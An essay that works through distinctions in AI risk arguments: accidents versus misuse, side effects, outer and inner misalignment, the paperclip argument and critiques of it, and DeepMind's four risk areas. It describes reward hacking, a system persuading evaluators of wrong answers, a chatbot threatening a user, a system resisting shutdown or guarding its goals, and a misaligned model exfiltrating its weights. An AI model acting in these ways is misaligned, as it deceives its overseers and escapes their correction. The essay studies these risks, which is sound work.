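# Unintended side effects and deliberate misuse in arguments about AI risk

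## Stated goals, side effects, misuse and misalignment

Writers on AI risk commonly distinguish between harm that people might do by deliberately using AI systems to hurt others and harm that systems might do while working towards goals that nobody meant to be dangerous. The distinction affects whether a developer should spend its effort on screening users or on changing how it trains its systems. Some critics reply that unintended harm is still the work of the people who gave the instructions and failed to see the consequences. Others object that the label "unintended" hides carelessness and commercial pressure. Much of this dispute is about what "intended" means and whose intention counts.

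### The cleaning robot and the vase

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate unintended harm with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more. Suppose its designers reward it only for cleaning quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path across the room. Going round the vase takes time, and breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot knocks it over and earns more than if it had gone round.

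The designers could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the office also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list everything in advance. Amodei and colleagues argue that designers who reward only a task usually wanted something closer to the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small simulated worlds for testing such agents, adds that an explicit list of constraints would be laborious to write and also brittle, so it would be unlikely to carry over to new situations.

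A general rule against disturbing things is also hard to write. One could penalise the robot according to how much the room differs from its starting state, but the robot would then resist every change, including those that people in the office make. One could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so that other people's changes no longer count against it. But standing still can itself do harm if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Under either rule, somebody still has to decide which changes matter, and the original score left out that judgement.

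A stated goal is the objective that a system receives, in words or as a training score. It usually leaves out much of what people want. In a podcast interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Dario Amodei called machine-learning systems "very literal minded" and contrasted them with people driving their children to school, who take care not to run anyone over without being told. Seth Baum, a risk researcher who also took part, was reminded of the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded. Amodei was describing the systems of 2016, which had little common sense to help them infer what was left unsaid. How well current systems do this is an empirical question.

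The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a result of an act that is neither the act's aim nor a means to that aim, whether or not anyone foresaw the result. A means is a result that someone brings about because it helps achieve the aim. If the robot had to smash a locked glass door to reach a dirty room, the smashed door would be a means. The broken vase was not a means, because the cleaning would have gone just as well if the vase had rolled away unharmed. The distinction is not always this clear, and philosophers have proposed several tests for it.

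*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that side effects can occur even when a system's objective matches what its user wants, because the system's model of the world leaves something out. It mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision, which would leave the office dirty without damaging anything in it.

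### Accidents and fault

Amodei and colleagues class both the broken vase and the disabled vision as accidents. They define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". They sort accidents by where the development process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, had the right objective but no practical way to evaluate it often enough, or had the right objective but trained the system on too little or poor data.

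The paper calls misuse "abuse" and includes it in a closing list of related problems, alongside privacy and fairness. Its example is a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. Amodei and colleagues support work on such problems but set them aside, apparently because, under their classification of accidents, the criminal's system has the objective its designer wanted. Better methods for stating objectives would therefore not protect the website. They think wrong objectives have general causes, such as a robot being able to see only part of the room it has to clean. This makes wrong objectives a subject for research, and more than a series of mistakes by individual designers.

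Their definition counts only "unexpected" harms as accidents. If a company expects a harm, does not want it, and goes ahead anyway, the result is neither an accident in their sense nor abuse. It is simpler to let "accident" mean any harm that nobody in charge of the system wanted, whether or not anyone was at fault. This fits ordinary usage. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about existential risk, the safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and blame Boeing for them.

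The law recognises several grades of fault, but recklessness and negligence matter most here. Recklessness is going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence is failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, explain the difference with car brakes. A driver who knows that the brakes are bad is reckless, and one who has never had them checked is negligent. They infer that developers must test their systems extensively before release to avoid being negligent. They offer no general threshold for deciding whether a risk revealed by the tests is small enough to take. They note that driving 30 miles an hour over the limit may be plainly reckless, but that 15 is harder to judge.

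### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm that the person wants. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues something its developer or user did not want it to.

Misuse and misalignment are close to being opposite failures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that anyone who plans to seize power using a very capable AI needs it to be at least somewhat aligned, because they could not reliably carry out the plan with a system they cannot control. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise write that misuse "presupposes a kind of alignment".

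The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad assessment of general-purpose AI, distinguishes two ways in which misalignment can arise. First, the stated goal can be a poor proxy for what people wanted. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Second, a system can learn the wrong lesson from training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had told the agent to go there, but during training, going to that spot had always meant collecting the coin.

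### Intended by whom?

Designers and users may want different things, which the phrase "designers or users" obscures. A chatbot that explains how to poison somebody does what its user wants but presumably not what its developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly defines misalignment relative to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written for Google DeepMind, sorts AI risks into four areas, partly by which actor has bad intent. It uses the developer's intent as its standard, defining misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against that intent. Read literally, this definition excludes cases where the developer wants the harm, though the paper does not present its four areas as exhaustive.

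The same ambiguity appears in informal debate. *Proposal*, a forum post, recommends calling the danger from unaligned AI an accident risk, as with heavy machinery, because it is an accident "from the point of view of the creators". A commenter answers that "accident" does not quite cover a contest with a powerful system that has its own aims, which sounds more like war. Both descriptions could be accurate for the same event, since the post is about what the makers intended and the comment is about what the system would be trying to do.

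Identifying whose intention is at issue does not settle what counts as intentional. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks described by other authors and records separately which entity causes each risk and whether it is intentional. The March 2026 version, which covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, attributes 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classes 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These figures measure what people have written about, not how often each harm occurs. Recording cause and intent separately is useful, but the coding rule treats a risk as intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which merges wanting a result with knowing that it will happen. Under this rule, a factory owner who expects soot to dirty the neighbours' washing, but would prefer that it didn't, falls into the same category as someone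 who dirties the washing out of spite.

Asking whether a harm was intended therefore means asking who wanted it (as an aim or as a means), who knew it would happen, and who carried it out. The last question requires distinguishing the instructor, the person or organisation (developer or user) that sets the goal, from the executor, the person or system that carries out the act. In the vase example, the designers are the instructor and the robot is the executor. Nobody wanted the vase broken, but it is unclear from the story whether the designers knew it might break.

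### Four cases

Four invented cases give different sets of answers.

The first case is the poisoner. Someone who wants to kill a relative asks a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is fatal, gets an answer, and puts that dose in the relative's tea.

The second is the unforeseen shortage. A firm uses an AI system to plan deliveries of medicines to pharmacies, and the stated goal is the lowest possible cost. Nobody at the firm has considered that the system might stop delivering to remote villages. It drops a few of them from its routes, and a patient in one dies for lack of insulin.

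The third case, the foreseen shortage, involves the same firm, system and death, but a test before launch had shown that the villages would lose their deliveries. The managers read the result and still launched on time, because a repair would have taken months. They had nothing against the villagers.

The fourth case involves a learned goal. The firm trains the system to send medicines to the patients who need them most. In all the training examples, those patients happened to live near large hospitals, and the system learned to keep large hospitals fully stocked. It continues to do this after launch, when the greatest need is in the villages, and again a patient dies. This case has the same structure as the example of the agent and the coin.

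| Case | Who wanted the harm? | Who knew it would come? | Who carried it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The poisoner | The user | The user; whether the chatbot recognised the purpose is open | The user, with the chatbot's help |
| 2. The unforeseen shortage | Nobody | Nobody at the firm | The system |
| 3. The foreseen shortage | Nobody | The firm's managers | The system |
| 4. The learned goal | No person; the system pursued a goal that led to it | No person; whether the system did is open | The system |

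Some of the table's entries are less certain than they look. It is disputed whether an AI system can want or know anything in the sense that matters for blame, and "nobody" in the second column refers to people. The entry "nobody at the firm" for the unforeseen shortage also needs qualification. In the interview with Amodei, Baum worried about how to assign liability when a system's makers did not want a harm but had built something almost bound to behave unpredictably. The firm may have known that learning systems behave in ways their makers don't expect, but had no idea that this one would abandon a village. Whether its ignorance was negligent depends on what a reasonable firm would have tested.

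The foreseen shortage is the hardest case to classify under the existing definitions. By Amodei and colleagues' definition it is not an accident, because the managers expected the result. Under Slattery and colleagues' coding rule it counts as intentional, as does the poisoning. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe accident risk as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risk as the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malice. Launching a system despite a known danger partly fits both descriptions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and they illustrate this with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first suspected the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking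 to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Whether the crash is closer to the foreseen shortage or the unforeseen one depends on how clearly those engineers saw the danger.

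## The paperclip argument, step by step

In the case of the unforeseen shortage, a delivery system with an ordinary business goal let one patient die. The paperclip argument extends the same pattern to a much more capable system. In its best-known version, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole earth into paperclip factories and everybody dies, although its builders meant no harm.

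### From magic wishes to paperclips

The worry predates the paperclip argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared learning machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In one tale, a man wishes on a monkey's paw for £200. His son then dies in factory machinery, and the company sends £200 as consolation.

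Wiener expected similar results from machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points with a strategy that destroyed the nation, if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

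In both examples people state their purpose incompletely and find out too late to step in. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses a machine that acts too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also argued, against the popular view, that machines can produce things people did not put into them. Draughts programs of the time could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, using tactics nobody had foreseen.

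The philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips to make two points in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first is that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have human-like motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making paperclips. The second is that a well-meaning team of programmers could produce such a system by making a big mistake in designing its goals. The same paper also raises a danger close to misuse, that the creators might deliberately build a superintelligence to serve only themselves.

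Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls it "perverse instantiation" when a system does what people ask in a way they did not foresee and would hate. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it does so by interfering with their facial muscles. Modest goals don't obviously avoid the problem. A system whose only goal is to make ten paperclips might never stop, because after the tenth it could always become slightly more certain that there were ten.

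### The premises

One can set out the argument as five premises.

1. People build an AI system that can change the world on a large scale, and they cannot stop or correct it in time.
2. Great capability does not by itself give a system good goals.
3. The goal this system pursues leaves out things that people care about.
4. For almost any goal, a system will do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal and gathers resources.
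5. A system that pushes hard enough towards an incomplete goal will use up what the goal leaves out.

The conclusion is that such a system could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. Wiener's examples support premise 3, and his point about speed supports premise 1. Premise 2 is Bostrom's, and writers usually call it the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two axes at right angles. Premise 4 also implies that the system would have a reason to resist people who tried to stop it. The argument needs premise 5 because otherwise leaving something out of a goal might lead only to mild neglect.

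The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues for premise 4 in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He says that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

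*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) uses a chess robot to explain why an AI might resist being switched off. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while switched off, then it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even without an animal instinct or a fear of death. Staying on is an instrumental goal, which is something a system seeks because it helps with many other goals. The claim that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence.

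Bostrom uses the same reasoning to explain why a system would keep its goal. Suppose its top goal is X, and it considers changing itself into a system that wants Y. It judges the change by its current goal and declines because the change would make X less likely. Bostrom sees a benefit in this, because a superintelligence that started out friendly could be relied on to stay friendly. He adds that the reasoning may not apply to humans, who often have no identifiable top goal. It applies to a system that has one, but whether future AI systems will have one is a separate question.

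### Two readings of the story

People tell the paperclip story in two ways. In one, somebody instructs the system to make paperclips, and it does so without the limits that any human employee would take for granted. The stated goal was wrong, which safety researchers call outer misalignment.

In the other version, nobody asks for paperclips. People train the system towards a sensible goal, but it learns to pursue a different one that looks arbitrary to them. This is inner misalignment, as in the hypothetical case of the system that learned to keep large hospitals stocked.

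According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many people took the story to be about a system that follows an instruction to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who described such a system on a mailing list, has since said that he meant a system whose training went wrong. The entry now uses the term "squiggle maximizer" for a system that fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. The new name makes the intended meaning clearer, because nobody would instruct a system to make squiggles. Bostrom's phrase about a mistake in designing the goal system fits either reading.

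The two versions call for different precautions. Better wording might protect people from a system that is too literal, but not from one that has learned to pursue something other than what the words describe. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a forum post, explains how the second problem could arise even when the system understands the words. Developers could reward a system whenever it makes people happy, and separately teach it what people mean by "happiness". The system's goal could still differ wildly from that meaning in unusual situations, because nothing in the training forced the two to match.

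So the defence that a system "was only following instructions" applies only to the version with a bad instruction. In that version, the system pursues the goal somebody gave it, and a careful reader of the instruction could in principle have found the error. The squiggle version has no such instruction. People may still be responsible for choosing an unreliable training method, which is a different fault from asking for the wrong thing.

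### Why a system would sacrifice what its goal omits

On either version, the system pursues a goal that leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when this leads to disaster. In its model, the world has L attributes that people value, and people are always better off with more of each. A constraint limits how much can exist at once, and every attribute takes up some of the available room. The system's stated goal depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The system changes the world step by step to increase the value of that goal, which either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

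The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the goal does mention, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This need not be terrible, since the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is terrible. For each level of true value, however low, there is a set of possible states of the world that are at least that good. The main condition is that every such set is compact, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink forever without the world becoming either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal then eventually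 drives the true value down to the chosen level or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that where the set is not compact, a system can pursue some incomplete goal to the limit while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

For example, suppose a firm can deliver up to 90 units of medicine a week, with a units going to a city, b to a town and c to some villages. The true value of a delivery plan is ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit a place receives is therefore worth less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as any place's supply approaches zero. The firm's stated goal is ln a + ln b, which omits the villages.

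| Units to city, town, villages | Total used | Stated goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 30, 30, 20 | 80 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 44.9, 44.9, 0.2 | 90 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

The stated goal rises at every step. The true value also rises at first, because the firm had 60 unused units and everybody could have more. The stated goal did not require the system to give the villages any of them, but a manager who checked the results at this point would see success on both measures. After that, the city and the town can gain much more only if the villages get less. The last step raises the stated goal by 0.8 and lowers the true value by 3.8.

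The example also shows why the conditions matter. If a rule guaranteed the villages 5 units, the highest-scoring plan would be (42.5, 42.5, 5), with a true value of 9.1, well above the original plan's. The final plan is worse than the original only if the villages' supply can fall below about half a unit. It also matters that each additional unit is worth less than the last, because if a unit of medicine were worth the same wherever it went, moving it from the villages to the city would leave the total value unchanged.

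Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the stated goal because those are easier to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four they include.

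The result assumes that everything people value competes for the same limited resources and that the system never stops optimizing. The proof cannot show how closely real systems match these assumptions. The result does not require the system to be brilliant or to seek power, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite it as an argument for catastrophic risk that does not rely on instrumental convergence.

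Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work within the model. One is to make the system leave every omitted attribute as it was. If the villages keep their original 10 units, the best plan is (40, 40, 10), worth 9.7, not far below the best possible value of 10.2 at (30, 30, 30). But the system must then protect things nobody listed, the same difficulty the cleaning robot's designers faced.

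The other remedy is to revise the stated goal at regular intervals. At (30, 30, 20) an extra unit does the most good in the villages, so the next goal should include them. The proof that this helps assumes that the system wastes nothing and that it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. The second assumption is close to Wiener's point about speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the system must not hinder people from changing its goal. If Omohundro is right that advanced systems tend to protect their goals, this condition is the most likely to fail.

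### Would an intelligent system reject a bad goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about. The premise that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. A system with general intelligence could also think about ethics, and would presumably notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

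Müller and Cannon give the example of a system whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Believers in the standard argument readily imagine the system reasoning that it cannot win while switched off, or that it might rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning should stop just before it considers whether winning at Go is worth all this. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but deny that the damage would be due to superintelligence.

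Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent system could think about ethics but doubts that it would change its goal as a result. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and its current standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will nearly always produce more of them. It might switch if a more powerful AI promised it a mountain of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused, but then it would be switching for the sake of paperclips. It could also know that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and have no reason to care.

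The reply assumes that a system can have a stable final goal, and Häggström admits some circularity here. The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them were enough to make the agent act on them. Häggström is sceptical that all three conditions hold but assigns this some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without removing it. Even if they did hold, humans might not survive. For example, if morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

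Häggström's argument seems stronger in this exchange. Müller and Cannon show that a highly intelligent system could think about right and wrong, but their argument also requires that such thinking would control what the system does. People sometimes knowingly act badly, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

However, the orthogonality thesis supports less than its defenders sometimes suggest. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some writers defend the claim that intelligent systems with bad goals are possible, then rely on the claim that they are likely. Even if a paperclip maximiser is possible, estimating how often training would produce one requires evidence about the goals training actually instils.

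### How useful is power?

Premise 4 is that power and resources help with almost any goal. Sharadin (2024), whose argument Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise, objects that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. A little money may help a chess player much more than none, but it doesn't follow that controlling the world would help more than a little money, and trying to take control has drawbacks of its own. A system might also find specialised ways of reaching its goal that work better than gathering power in general.

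Dung had earlier replied that a system sufficiently superior to human beings could disempower them easily and would benefit greatly from doing so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that the answer depends on the goal. Vast resources would hardly help with a time-limited goal such as "have fun tonight", but more resources always help with an open-ended one such as "maximise pleasure". They think that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They also point out that a system can use a specialised method and gain power as well, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

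Their reply works for a system that is far superior to people and has an open-ended goal. It is much weaker for a system that plans next week's deliveries and could gain little from taking over a government. Sharadin's objection therefore leaves premise 4 intact for the paperclip maximiser but weakens the claim that the argument works for almost any goal.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a related objection. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks that calling catastrophe the default outcome greatly overstates the case, according to Salib and Goldstein's *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve long sequences of them. This is a reasonable reply, since resources gained early are useful mainly for later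 decisions.

### Models that grasp context

Salib and Goldstein's own objection is that large language models do not seem to maximise anything. These models, which came after the classic arguments, learn mainly by imitating human text and tend to behave in broadly human ways. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine one of them counting and recounting a pile of paperclips until it had consumed the world.

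As part of this objection, a commenter on *Superintelligence 12* imagines telling a system to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter asks why we should suppose that the system understands the first half of that instruction if it cannot understand the second. According to the guide's summary, Bostrom answers that an AI asked to make people smile does know what they meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant.

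That answer suits a system whose programmers must write down its goal before it understands anything. Language models learn ordinary language well before developers train them to carry out tasks, so developers can use that understanding to set the goal. Bostrom himself suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out what they really meant by a request. The models' understanding of language makes the story of the too-literal machine less plausible for current systems. It is a weaker objection to the squiggle version, in which the system understands what people meant but has learned to pursue something else.

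The other part of the objection, that today's models are not maximisers, affects premise 5. In the medicine example, the highest possible score on the stated goal is about 7.6, and the disaster comes from pursuing the last 0.1. A system that stopped at 7.5 could leave the villages 5 units, for a true value of 9.1. The villagers would have lost half their supply, but the overall result would still be much better than at the start.

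Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a similar objection, that future systems may follow many competing habits learned in training rather than maximise a single goal. They reply that a system that can plan would still identify resources as useful even if it were not a perfect maximiser, and that training could reinforce habits of acquiring resources because they are useful. This is a good defence of premise 4, but it does not restore Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of disaster, which requires a system that pursues its stated goal to the limit.

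Salib and Goldstein don't expect imitation to protect people indefinitely. When they wrote in May 2025, developers had recently begun adding a second stage to the training of language models. This stage rewards long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers, in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check them. It resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that people sometimes could not understand. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the more a model learns by optimising for a score, the further its goals may drift from the human ones it first imitated.

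## The case for keeping misuse and misalignment apart

People who first hear the paperclip argument often assume it is about somebody using an AI to kill. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, complained about this in 2023 in the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He said some listeners keep assuming it even after he has corrected them 25 times, because an AI that kills people against its makers' wishes sounds to them like science fiction. Policymakers may have a milder form of the same habit. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, they have started to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment.

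### Did the people who switched it on want this?

Suppose an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, kills everyone. Byrnes wants a simple way to distinguish cases where the people who switched it on wanted that to happen from cases where they didn't. Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, asks more broadly whether the developers intended the harm the system did. He thinks the distinction is clearer when people also consider harms short of extinction, such as a worldwide totalitarian government. That seems right, because some people want to rule but hardly anybody wants extinction.

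Milder cases of unwanted behaviour have already occurred. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls that chatbot misaligned because nobody intended it to send such messages, but leaves open whether they are early signs of anything worse.

Bensinger also counts it as an accident if someone builds a powerful system in order to become dictator but loses control of it, and the system causes a different disaster. His reason is that the builder's goal doesn't matter if the builder is completely unable to achieve it. The disaster would look much the same if a well-meaning builder had lost control. The rule classifies disasters by their cause and doesn't make the builder any less guilty.

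David Krueger, who wrote the post, objects that the word "accident" excuses careless developers. Bensinger doesn't read the word that way, and he sees a practical problem with calling the danger "recklessness" instead. Researchers who don't feel reckless may conclude that the warning is meant for somebody else. People would also argue about developers' states of mind when they should be looking at the system.

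Byrnes calls the division "pretty solid" but not "rock solid", and gives a war as a counterexample. Two countries each tell an AGI to win, accepting that it will kill enemies and bystanders, and together the systems kill everyone. Each system did the kind of thing its generals wanted, but no general wanted everyone dead. The catastrophe therefore counts as intended or unintended depending on whether one judges the systems' behaviour or the outcome. Byrnes accepts that accident and misuse do not cover every catastrophe, but he regards such wars as edge cases and thinks a power-seeking AI that kills everyone is clearly on the unintended side.

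### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues, in their 2025 paper for Google DeepMind, use four areas of risk, which leaves room for cases like the war.

| Area | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the system to take actions that cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A system gives answers that convince its overseers, although it knows they are wrong |
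| Mistakes | The system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would lead to harmful consequences the developer did not intend | A system running a power grid burns out a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | People hand over political and economic decisions bit by bit until they have lost control |

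Neither the user nor the developer wants the harm in the misalignment and mistake rows. The rows differ in whether the system causes the harm "knowingly", a word Shah and colleagues use in a very broad sense. In their more precise definition, a system is misaligned if it does harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would disapprove of. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must lie in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the reason into words. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict it.

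A harm has an extrinsic reason when it comes from the circumstances. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't said so. The joke is a mistake, because the harm depends on something the chatbot couldn't have known.

Under this definition, a system can "know" things that people wouldn't ordinarily say it knew. Software that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often is misaligned if part of it changes the evaluation according to an applicant's protected status. A system can also be misaligned while sincerely believing it is doing right. For example, a trading system that earns reward for profits, and loses reward only when somebody catches it insider trading, might come to believe that its trades are legitimate, even though its training led it to commit fraud.

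The definition makes more sense given the remedy Shah and colleagues have in mind, informed oversight. If overseers knew everything the system knew when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, they could rule out misalignment. They could not rule out mistakes this way. If a system designs a new compound without any information about its destructive properties, inspecting the system will not reveal the danger. Testing the system, releasing it in stages and making it more capable are better protection against mistakes. Shah and colleagues think these ordinary precautions work well enough that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

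The boundary between mistakes and misalignment is still blurred in places. The paper's everyday example of a mistake is an AI that took a sarcastic remark seriously and recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. But if a probe could detect the sarcasm in the model's internal activity, the reason for the bad advice would apparently be intrinsic to the model, and the same advice would count as misaligned. Experiments are needed to determine what systems know when they cause harm.

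Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to fall into more than one of the four areas. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In such a case, Shah and colleagues would use safeguards against both misuse and misalignment.

Their definition of misuse excludes harm that the developer wants, but the general distinction between misuse and misalignment can include it. Anthropic's instructions for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces in part, list AI models with harmful values, mistakes by AI models, and misuse by humans as separate sources of catastrophe. The instructions also warn against a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself".

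### Replacing the instructor

Whether a risk counts as structural depends on whether changing one party would have prevented the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that the other categories imply similar questions. People who think about misuse ask what would have happened if a malicious person had lacked access to the technology or had different motives. People who think about accidents imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer.

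These questions suggest a substitution test, which checks whether the harm would remain if a well-meaning instructor replaced the original one and the system stayed the same. If the harm disappears, the case is misuse, but if it remains, better intentions would not have prevented it.

The test works well for the poisoner. A well-meaning user might ask the chatbot the same question, perhaps to decide whether to lock a medicine away from a child, and get the same answer, but nobody would die. The test also works for the learned goal. The firm already meant well and had asked for the right thing, yet the system would still keep the large hospitals stocked and neglect the villages. It would do so because of its training examples, so it is misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense.

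The unforeseen shortage would also have happened with a well-meaning instructor, so it was not misuse. We can't tell from this test whether the system was misaligned or mistaken. If its own data showed that patients would go without insulin, and it dropped the villages because its training rewarded only low cost, the reason was intrinsic to the system, which was therefore misaligned. If the firm's records wrongly listed another supplier for those villages, the system could not have known that patients would go without insulin, and dropping the villages was a mistake.

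The case of the foreseen shortage has no clear answer because "well-meaning" can mean either lacking malice or caring enough to prevent harm. The managers bore the villagers no ill will, so a replacement who merely lacked malice would also have launched on time and the patient would have died, whereas one who cared enough to wait months for the repair would have saved the patient.

One could change the test to assume a more careful instructor. The patient in the foreseen shortage then survives, but the other two might too, because a careful firm could have checked before launch what would happen to remote villages, or included patients far from hospitals in the training examples. This version is good at finding possible negligence, but it no longer separates a bad instructor from a bad system.

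In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes an even harder case. Bob can save his struggling business by buying an AI to plan its strategy. He suspects that if businesses keep doing this, such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he probably buys one anyway. Eventually, the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

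Replacing Bob with somebody more public-spirited would hardly help, because other owners would still buy. Replacing every owner would prevent the disaster, and so would replacing the systems with ones that cared about people. Grace concludes that the disaster required both Bob's choice and the systems' strange goals, and considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. Byrnes treats mixed cases as exceptions. The test is most useful if they are as rare as he thinks, since it depends on a single instructor whose purpose makes the difference.

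### Different safeguards for bad users and bad systems

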